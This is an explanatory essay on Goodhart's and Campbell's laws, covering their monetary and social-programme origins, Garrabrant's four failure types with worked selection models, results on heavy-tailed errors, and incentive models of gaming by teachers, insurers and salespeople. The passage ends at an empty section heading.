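# Goodhart's law in organisations: gamed measures, hard-to-fake behaviour and selection in hierarchies

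## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it to steer or reward behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while working at the Bank of England. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached much the same conclusion slightly earlier, through his work on evaluating social programmes. Writers now apply the law to schools, hospitals, police forces, companies and machine learning.

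*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) gives an example from the schools of Texarkana. Around 1970, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. According to Campbell, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the children the answers to particular questions on the final test, which raises a child's score whether or not the child has learned anything else. Most observers thought this was a scandal, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that one test.

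The *goal* is what an organisation wants, which in Texarkana was better-educated children. It is usually hard to observe directly. The *measure* is the observable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the test score. A measure becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it. *Gaming* means raising the measure by actions that do not serve the goal. Economists call the party that sets the reward the *principal* and the party that responds to it the *agent*, such as a school district and a contractor, a ministry and a hospital, or an employer and an employee. The contractors' defence amounts to denying that there was any goal beyond the measure, and a principal who wrote only the measure into the contract can say little in reply.

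### Goodhart and the money supply

Goodhart's own case involved no such cheating. In the late 1960s economists were arguing over whether a government could restrain inflation by restraining the quantity of money. The answer depended largely on whether the demand for money was predictable, meaning that people and firms would hold a stable amount at given incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the estimates the Bank published in 1970 looked quite stable for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure of monetary conditions.

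The Bank then put the finding to use. Britain's main banks had worked under direct limits on credit almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable, and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could drop the limits and rely on interest rates alone. The Treasury feared a credit explosion but gave way, and the new regime began in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation for £M3 had broken down. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, although rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973.

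Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown to the change of regime, whereas critics blamed loose monetary policy. Banks were now free to compete for deposits and offered much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back into a bank. Each such loan increased £M3 without any new spending. M1, which the Bank had not chosen, remained predictable.

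Something similar happened in most developed countries. Goodhart describes the pattern in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years might explain why the old relations weakened in general. They do not explain why the worst breakdowns came in whichever monetary total the central bank had picked. That was the observation behind the sentence he offered to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", he wrote, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. (In the memoir he words it more strongly, and the regularity simply "will collapse".)

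Central banks tended to choose the monetary total whose past relation to incomes looked steadiest. Some of that steadiness was probably luck, so the relation would be expected to weaken afterwards even without any pressure on it. If that were the only cause, the chosen total should have ended up looking about as steady as the others, but Goodhart found that it looked the least steady. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites supporting work by Andersen on a range of developed economies. In each economy, the targeted total related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones.

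The breakdown of one statistical relation did not discredit £M3 in Britain, because another, looser one appeared to survive. £M3 had surged and fallen before inflation did, and Goodhart recalls that this left nearly all British monetarists more convinced that broad money was the measure to watch. In 1978 the Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* still gave reasons for a "shift of emphasis" towards monetary totals.

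Economists usually group Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. Goodhart agrees that this is the core of his law, but adds that the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be able to claim success, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

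### Campbell's two laws

Campbell worked in evaluation research, which tries to establish whether social programmes have any effect. He wrote that the more a quantitative indicator (his term for a measure) influences a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it is meant to track. He treated these as two laws and claimed they held "at least for the U.S. scene", though he thought the problem might be universal because the literature on Soviet production goals described the same harm.

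Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, show why he wanted two. Campbell takes the example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. When superiors and the public press a force to raise its rate, officers can decline to record a complaint, or delay recording it until they have solved the case. That makes the rate misleading but leaves the detective work roughly unchanged. Plea bargaining allows something worse, because the measure can then damage justice as well as the statistics. A burglar caught in the act can get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confesses to, the better the deal. Skolnick believed that many of these men were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

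Campbell gives other, similar examples. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they hurried interviews and made poor placements. When it rated them by placements, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged it by weight, and the smallest when they judged it by number of items. In Vietnam, the American military adopted the "body count" as a cautious correction to inflated estimates of enemy casualties, then began to judge battalions by it. Campbell thought the pressure to have bodies to count lay behind the massacre at My Lai.

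Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and a list of cases that went wrong cannot show how often things go wrong. His comparison of two sets of figures from Chicago is more useful, because the figures were under different amounts of pressure. The city's vote counts had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Hardly anyone had used the census for decisions until shortly before he wrote, so hardly anyone had a reason to falsify it.

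### The wording that stuck

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the version of Goodhart's law that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the spread of audit through British universities, and restates Keith Hoskin. A year earlier, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, Hoskin (1996) had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called it an inevitable corollary of accountability. The timing probably helped the phrase spread. Word counts in The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) show "accountability" becoming more common in print from about 1965 and rising more steeply after 1985, when use of "metrics" also began to rise.

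The three formulations make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities, which an economist can test by estimating it again after the policy has changed. It can hold even if no one is dishonest. Campbell's is about people with something to gain, and it predicts more corruption the more a measure is used. Unlike Goodhart's, it also covers damage to the work itself. Strathern's includes only the claim that the measure stops being a good one, and leaves out the degrees, the mechanism and the damage to the work, which makes it easy to remember but hard to test.

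A 2026 blog note, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. That seems right when they are talking about organisations. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suggest that the term is now used so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous, so they distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal.

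There is also a small dispute over whether Goodhart or Campbell came first. Jeff Rodamar investigated it in 2018 and concluded that Campbell did. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, a page of research notes, lists the dates: Campbell gave conference presentations in May and October 1974, with forerunners back to about 1969, and Goodhart's papers date from July 1975. Campbell's printed text supports the May date, as it mentions a version he gave that month at Visegrád, in Hungary. The fourteen-month gap matters little, since the psychologist and the monetary economist seem to have worked independently. The notes give a sensible explanation for the coincidence, which is that by the mid-1970s governments had used numbers to guide policy for long enough that the failures were showing.

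In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a related problem, which he called the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy drills its officials in following rules as a means to some end, and in time they treat following the rules as the end. Merton's official turns an applicant away over a missing form and believes that he has done his job well. He is not chasing a bonus or hiding anything, unlike the officer who knowingly leaves a complaint out of the book, so an audit will do much less about him than about someone who conceals the gap between measure and goal.

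### What does not follow

Measurement can still be useful despite these failures. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable when teachers aim at general competence, but that problems arise when they teach for the score itself. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, starts from the premise that measures help both to understand a system and to motivate the people in it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list many gamed measures but do not call for abandoning measurement.

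Not every target fails, either. The American cost-of-living index fits Campbell's law poorly. In his own paper, Campbell describes it as a recognised tool for public decisions and, a few pages later, as one of the measures that "seem relatively immune to distortion". Using a measure for decisions therefore does not by itself determine whether it will be distorted, and he urged researchers to study how such measures resist distortion. According to Canadian Government Executive's *Strengthen accountability for results*, a New Zealand programme that set government agencies ten shared targets had brought dramatic improvements in all ten areas by 2017. That may well be true, but real progress and gaming would both raise a targeted measure, so the claim needs support from a source that the targets did not affect.

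English emergency departments in the 2000s had a target for waiting times, and a patient survey provided an outside check on the official figures. Thomas and Uminsky cite data that the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compiled. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points, so the official figure was very likely too high. The comparison doesn't show whether waits became shorter after the target was introduced, and they may have done so even if departments gamed it.

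It is as hard to tell whether a target caused harm as whether it caused an improvement. A witness from Bristol Eye Hospital told a House of Commons committee that the hospital had cancelled follow-up appointments to meet a waiting-time target, and that 25 people had lost their sight in two years. A columnist in the health-service magazine HSJ found this awful but doubted that the government's targets were at fault. When the press blamed the "target culture" for deaths at Stafford hospital, Talbot (2009) objected in *Damned Targets?* that the truth was more complicated. Hospitals also fail patients for reasons unrelated to targets, so a target can be wrongly blamed for harm that happened while it was in force.

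So some measures keep their meaning once people have a reason to raise them and others don't, and Strathern's sentence gives no way to tell in advance which will. The difference must depend partly on how hard the measure is for the agent to game. This makes costly signals relevant, since they are actions that show a quality because they are harder for those who lack it. It also matters what a hierarchy does, over many rounds of promotion, to the people it measures. An organisation that promotes by a measure is also choosing its future managers by it, and in the kind of organisation that the sociologist Robert Jackall called a moral maze, advancement depends mainly on how superiors and peers see a manager.

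## Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) identifies four ways a measure can fail to track its goal, only one of which is deliberate gaming, and illustrates each with basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ (*regressional*). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk (*extremal*). Someone who wants to be taller will not grow by practising basketball (*causal*). Someone hoping to turn professional can lie about his height (*adversarial*).

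Except for the liar's case, these failures can happen in an organisation where everyone is honest and doing their best. Manheim and Garrabrant later made simple mathematical models of the four types and divided some of them into subtypes.

### Regressional: picking luck along with quality

In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking for error. This happens almost every time someone selects by an inexact measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exception in which a measure overstates everyone by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

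Suppose an employer wants ability, V, and sees only a test score, M = V + noise. Ability and noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of M is then 2, and the covariance of V with M is 1, because V varies with itself and not with the noise. For normal variables the best estimate of V from M is

E[V | M] = Cov(V, M) / Var(M) × M = M/2.

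Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score.

The employer now hires the top 1% by score. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the new staff average 3.77 on the test. Their average ability is half of that, 1.88. An employer who could see ability directly could have hired staff with an average ability of 2.67.

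| Share hired | Average score M | Average ability V | Average V if the employer could see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Stricter selection keeps bringing in better people, but it also widens the gap between the ability their scores suggest and their actual ability. Only a little over a quarter of the top 1% by score are also in the top 1% by ability. Garrabrant still advises choosing the highest score, since no available alternative does better, and discounting it when forecasting. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect cannot be avoided, but in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* Manheim calls it an avoidable mistake. Both claims can be true, because employers who expect the gap can allow for it even though they can't prevent it.

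North Carolina's school awards were close to this model. From 1997 the state honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains in test scores. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found that the smallest schools were 23 times more likely to win than the largest. Small schools were also over-represented at the bottom. All but one of the elementary schools to which the state sent assistance teams were among the smallest 40%. An average over few pupils varies more from year to year, because a handful of gifted or unruly children can change it. A disturbance on the day of the test, such as a dog barking in the parking lot, can also change it.

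Kane and Staiger separated luck from lasting differences by checking how much of a school's result carried over into later years. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 56% of the variance in average gains did not persist. For an elementary school of average size, *Improving School Accountability Measures* puts the lasting share of the variance in reading gains at less than half, so a model that is half noise is realistic. Schools can be rated more reliably without inspectors by using a weighted average of several years' scores, which more than doubled the share of variation in later results that the ratings could predict.

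Whether the regressional case counts as Goodhart's law is debatable. In the hiring model, an extra point of M raises the expected value of V by half a point both at the top of the range and in the middle, so the measure has not deteriorated where the employer uses it. But the correlation between M and V falls from 0.71 among all applicants to about 0.30 within the top 1%, only because the people hired have such similar scores. The test is therefore still good for deciding whom to hire, but poor for ranking the new staff against each other.

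### Extremal: leaving the range anyone has checked

An extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the measure beyond the range in which people observed its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the true relation is a curve that looks like a straight line over the ordinary range. In the other, something changes at a boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the gauge starts to read too low.

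Working hours are a measure of this kind. In 1914 the British government suspended its limits on hours in munitions factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, used records that investigators for a government health committee had collected, mostly in 1916. Output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, and at a decreasing rate beyond it. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, his estimates put the threshold at 49 hours a week. Working 10% more hours went with about 10% more output below the threshold and less than 2% more above it, an increase that is hard to distinguish from zero. The committee had also concluded that seven days' labour produced six days' output.

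Factories paid most of these workers by the piece, so they lost money if they idled, which makes fatigue a more likely explanation than idling. Pencavel admits that his small data set may look "almost anecdotal". soon.works also cites a modern call-centre study that found no threshold, so the 49-hour figure probably doesn't apply everywhere.

A measure can also track its goal well on average but fail among the highest scorers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example about AI outputs that applies equally well to job applicants. Two common types each make up 49% of the pool. Their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6, and they score 0.62 and 0.48, so the measure ranks them correctly. A rare third type makes up the remaining 2%. Its quality is 0.4, but it scores 0.64 because the measure also rewards something irrelevant. The correlation between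 score and quality across the whole pool is about 0.88, but an employer who hires just the very highest scorers from a large pool will get only the worst type.

Garrabrant recommends choosing a high score, but not one so high that it comes from unfamiliar conditions. In this example, the employer would hire candidates who score 0.62 rather than those who score 0.64. He advises the opposite for ordinary noise.

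### Causal: acting on the measure

Regressional and extremal failures can arise when an organisation only selects among existing cases, but a causal failure requires it to intervene. A measure and a goal may be correlated because progress towards the goal raises the measure, or because a third factor improves both. Raising the measure by some other means then leaves the goal no closer.

Suppose a retailer notices that its best-run branches have the tidiest stockrooms, and orders every branch to tidy up. The tidiness was a by-product of good management. Once every branch has followed the order, head office can no longer judge a manager by the stockroom.

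In a school example from Manheim and Garrabrant, pupils' results on two tests correlate, partly because some children are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking in general, the whole class may do better on both tests, but the results will probably correlate less strongly than before. The pupils are not necessarily worse off, but more of the same training will achieve less. The failure can happen even when planners understand the system. A planner who understands wind perfectly can still build so many windmills in one place that they change the wind speeds on which the plan relied.

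Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the other types by testing whether the failure disappears when one only picks cases where the measure is already high, without doing anything to raise it. The retailer could have used tidiness to choose which manager to promote, provided the managers did not know it was being used. The munitions failure is extremal, because factories that had drifted into 80-hour weeks on their own would presumably have had the same tired workers as factories under orders.

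### Adversarial: someone else wants a high score

Once the managers learn that tidy stockrooms lead to promotion, the failure becomes adversarial, which is the type that covers gaming. A person whose goals differ from the organisation's now has a reason to raise the measure, and needs only some influence over it to do so.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by where the agent's motive comes from. In some, which they associate with Campbell's law, the agent already has its own aims and exploits a measure that the principal was going to use anyway. In others, the principal's reward creates the motive. They call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred them for the money. The Texarkana contractors, whose pay depended on test scores, are an example of the cobra effect.

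Staff can manipulate school test scores, which are also noisy. Kane and Staiger note that states often excused pupils who were absent, had learning disabilities or spoke little English, which gave staff considerable scope to influence whose results counted. Massachusetts and Colorado responded by counting absent pupils as failing.

Adversaries also make the other types worse. Garrabrant points out that tampering with a few extreme cases is easier than tampering with all of them, and a strict selector picks the extreme cases. The 2% of applicants in the example above might be people who have found out what the test rewards. He suggests keeping measures secret from staff, which is hard to do for long if pay or promotion visibly depends on them. Economists treat the agent's behaviour as a choice about where to direct effort.

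### When stricter selection does harm

In the hiring model, stricter selection always brought in better people, but that result depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treated the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, but varied how the discrepancy is distributed. They found that the outcome depends on the distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare.

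A normal distribution has a light tail. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A power law has a heavy tail. Doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by roughly the same factor, however large the error is, so very large errors are uncommon but not negligible.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further eventually stops helping the goal, from a *strong* one, where it eventually harms the goal.

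A sales force shows how the harm can arise. Suppose a firm ranks 10,000 salespeople by their yearly sales. Skill brings in between 0 and 10 units per person, spread evenly. Luck adds nothing for 99% of them, but gives the other 1% a windfall contract worth between 50 units and several thousand. If the firm promotes the top half by sales, their average skill is about 7.5. Promoting only the top 10% raises the average to 9.1, but promoting only the top 2% lowers it to 7.5 again, because half of them had windfalls. Everyone in the top 1% had a windfall, and their average skill is 5, the same as if the firm had chosen people at random. Promoting an even smaller share only selects people with larger windfalls.

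El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same rise and fall occurs when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law. In their explanation, if an able person and a less able person both clear a very high bar, the less able one needed more luck. Under a power law, the more luck a person needed, the further their luck can be expected to exceed that amount. The less able person therefore tends to clear the bar by a wider margin, so the highest scores tend to go to the less able.

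If luck is exponentially distributed, which lies between heavy-tailed and normal luck, people who clear the bar exceed it by the same expected amount however much luck they needed. Scores above the bar then have no relation to ability, and average ability levels off, which is the weak law. With normal luck, the expected overshoot shrinks as the required luck grows, so the abler person stays ahead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case "very weak" because the correlation between score and ability among those selected falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

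Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe the same contrast by looking at what makes up a very high total. If ability and luck are normally distributed, a person with a very high total is usually both fairly able and fairly lucky, but if the distributions are heavy-tailed, the total comes almost entirely from one or the other. They warn that people assume normal distributions by default and draw conclusions that are too reassuring.

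For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be, based on the correlation between measure and goal in the whole pool. A correlation of 0.9 would justify turning away only about half the candidates. A correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. These figures don't apply generally, because when the goal also has a heavy tail, it matters which tail is heavier. In one of their examples, both followed power laws, with the thinner tail on the goal, and selection became harmful only at about one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure remains excellent, since a very high score then usually indicates a very high value of the goal.

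Selection can lose everything it had gained, but it can do worse than choosing at random only if the measure's errors depend on the goal. Suppose a bank ranks traders by profit, and those with the worst judgement also take the wildest risks. The top of the ranking will fill up with reckless traders who have been lucky so far, and they may well be worse than the average trader. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that there is no limit to how bad this can get if the tail of the error is thickest where the goal is lowest.

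Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more, selection keeps improving the goal even if they are correlated, a case they call *benign*. In their heavy-tailed example, selection drives the goal down to its minimum. They reserve "strong" for that outcome and call the independent heavy-tailed case "weak", whereas *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) keeps the older usage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found signs of light tails in the machine-learning scoring models they tested, but thought independence probably fails in practice.

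### Which type is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and they can be hard to separate even in Goodhart's own case. Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind the original law. But the breakdown of £M3 seems to fit the causal type at least as well, because it followed the Bank of England's own change of regime and did not require any commercial bank to care about the measure. If the relation had been steady partly by luck, the breakdown was also partly regressional.

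The taxonomy does not show which type dominates in a given organisation, and the choice of remedy depends on the type. For example, secrecy does not reduce noise, and several years of data do little to help when the relation between the measure and the goal breaks down at the extremes. The results about tails are also hard to apply, because they require the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, and nobody can observe the goal directly. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications as future work.

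A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post doubted that independent noise is the right model, arguing that measures usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, which is the extremal type. That is plausible for the worst failures, but the North Carolina awards went wrong largely because of sampling error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that none of the four mechanisms guarantees harm, and recommends validating a measure under the selection pressure it will face.

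Kane and Staiger's method helps distinguish luck from lasting differences between schools, because only the lasting differences recur from year to year. But it cannot separate good teaching from gaming, since a school that excuses its weakest pupils from the test every spring will also look good year after year.

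## How rewarding a measure redirects effort

School staff who excuse weak pupils from a test are putting their effort into what earns a reward. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, by the American management scholar Steven Kerr, is the best-known account of why organisations so often reward the wrong thing. It first appeared in 1975, and Kerr (1995) updated its examples.

The claims division of a large American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This mostly caught underpayments, because customers who received too much usually kept quiet. The doctor's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the patient had had, but writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New staff therefore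 soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The yearly pay rises made this worse. The company gave 5% to at most two outstanding people in each section, 4% to nearly everyone else, and 3% to people whom other companies might have fired for negligence. Careful work was therefore worth about one percentage point. An employee who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise, so attendance was worth four or five points. Employees could also game the attendance rule, because it counted each absence once, however many days it lasted. Someone on a second absence could avoid a third by staying at home until the first was more than six months old.

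Some of Kerr's examples are stronger evidence than others. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees look indefensible, but perhaps most people who reach such a hearing really are incapacitated. Measuring how many verdicts the money changed would require results from a county that paid a flat fee.

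Kerr offers several explanations for these systems. Managers like simple, objective standards and reward what they can see, so a university rewards publications, which are easier to demonstrate than good teaching. Sometimes managers care more about fairness than about results, and sometimes they are hypocrites who are getting the behaviour they want.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to Kerr's word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may then be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. A university might pay for research and rely on professional pride for teaching. This works only if people do a fair amount of unrewarded work anyway. Kerr accepts that some do, but calls the employer in such cases a "fortunate bystander".

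### Several tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an economic model of the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began by asking why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even in jobs with good measures of output. Earlier theory had implied that employers should tie pay to results and hold back only because workers dislike losing money through bad luck.

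In the model, the agent divides effort between tasks. The principal sees a measure that equals the effort on a task plus random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward rate, α, for each unit of the measure. The best rate is the one that leaves the two parties with the most between them, after subtracting the burden of the effort and of the risk. The fixed sum can then divide the gain in any way they like. When the tasks do not interfere with each other, the best rate for a task is

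α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²).

B′ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error, and C″ is how quickly further effort becomes more burdensome. The reward should therefore be weaker when the measure is noisier.

The answer changes when tasks compete for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher can work on basic skills (task 1), which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking (task 2), which it does not. The best reward for test scores is then

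α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other. For each extra unit of task 1, the teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of task 2, so the numerator is the value of the extra basic teaching minus the value of the thinking it displaces.

Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and a unit of thinking is worth 1.5, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.8 units of thinking. The numerator is then 1 − (1.5 × 0.8) = −0.2. The formula therefore gives a small penalty for good scores, but teachers could avoid a penalty by letting scores fall, so the school should not reward test scores at all, however accurate the test. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger than it would otherwise be.

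Another of their cases is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without these. The builder will do a certain amount of work with no bonus, since people enjoy working up to a point. On a flat fee, the builder has no preference about how to divide that time, and so follows the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on detail less profitable than an hour spent on finishing, so the builder spends every hour on finishing. A flat fee is therefore the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

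That result depends on the extreme assumption that the builder sees an hour on one task as a perfect substitute for an hour on another. A real builder who takes pride in joinery probably wouldn't abandon it for a small bonus. Some evidence does fit the milder prediction that employers weaken rewards when important work is hard to measure. At the time, the owner of a franchised fast-food restaurant typically kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned one usually had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees, unlike managers on commission, have a reason not to run the restaurant down for the sake of this year's sales, because they also own its future value.

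*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes measures by two properties, risk and distortion, and treats many problems of incentive design as trade-offs between them. Risk comes from noise, and distortion depends on whether an agent's actions affect the measure and the goal in the same way. A farm's harvest is a noisy measure of a farmhand's work because it depends heavily on the weather, but the farmhand can do little to increase it without also helping the farm. The insurer's count of complaints could be exact, yet staff could lower it by overpaying.

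### A small model of gaming

We can calculate the loss from distortion in a simple case. Suppose an employee does an amount a of real work and an amount g of gaming. The burden of real work on the employee is a²/2, so each further unit is more tiring than the last. The burden of gaming is g²/(2k), where a larger k makes gaming easier. The measure is a + g, but the goal is a alone. The employer pays w for each unit of the measure, on top of a fixed salary.

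The employee adds real work until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = w. The same reasoning for gaming gives g = kw. The value of the arrangement to both sides together is the real work minus the two costs:

a − a²/2 − g²/2k = w − (1 + k)w²/2.

Pay cancels out of the value because it only moves money from the employer to the worker. The effort spent on gaming still lowers the value, since the employer has to offer a salary that makes the whole job worth taking, including the pointless parts. The value is highest at w = 1/(1 + k).

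| Ease of gaming, k | Best reward rate, w | Real work at that rate | Measure at that rate | Value at that rate | Value at full strength (w = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.125 | −1 |

With no reward, the employee does nothing and the value is 0. A full-strength reward is no better at k = 1 and worse at k = 3, where the employee produces one unit of real work and three of gaming. The work adds 0.5 after subtracting its own cost, and the gaming subtracts 1.5, so the value is −1.

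At the best reward rate, the measure is 1 in every row, although the real work behind it falls from 1 to a quarter. An employer who sees only the measure cannot tell these situations apart. A weaker reward does not make the measure more accurate, because gaming makes up k/(1 + k) of it whatever the reward rate. Halving the reward halves both the gaming and the real work. Only a lower k reduces gaming's share, and audits and measures that resist gaming are meant to lower it.

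Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that manipulation can affect the best reward exactly as noise does. When B′ and C″ both equal 1, their single-task formula becomes 1/(1 + rσ²), which is 1/(1 + k) with rσ² in place of k.

In this model, real work always rises with the reward, even when the overall result is bad, because gaming wastes effort without harming the goal. If each unit of gaming also does d units of damage, as when drilling for a test crowds out other teaching, the best rate becomes (1 − dk)/(1 + k). At k = 3, a third of a unit of damage for each unit of gaming brings the best rate down to zero. With any more damage, the goal itself gets worse as the reward rises. Evidence that people gamed a target therefore does not show whether the target did harm. That also requires evidence about the goal, which few field studies have.

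### Test scores and software sales

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who tried to improve her own performance rating in 1989 by giving geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools. They looked for classrooms whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely blocks of identical answers. Good teaching can also produce a jump, but pupils usually keep part of what they have learned and don't all give the same answers to the same run of questions. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum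 because careful cheats leave fewer traces. It also doesn't show whether the other classrooms responded to the pressure with better teaching or more drilling.

People can game a measure without breaking any rule. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Ian Larkin, 2014) studied salespeople at a large software vendor who earned a higher commission rate as they sold more within a quarter. The same deal therefore paid a salesperson more in a good quarter than in a poor one.

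Suppose the commission rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% above that. A $200,000 deal earns the salesperson $10,000 in a poor quarter and $20,000 in one where sales have already passed $1 million. If a 10% discount persuades the customer to sign during the good quarter, the salesperson still earns $18,000. The vendor gives up $20,000 of revenue and pays $8,000 more in commission.

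Larkin found that salespeople agreed to lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal paid them best, and put the cost to the vendor at 6–8% of revenue. The measure was very close to its goal, since both were sales of the same software and the vendor could count them exactly. To game it, the salespeople needed only control over the date and the price. Larkin's figure is the cost of the mispricing, not the net effect of commission, which may also have made people sell harder.

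### The four-hour target in English hospitals

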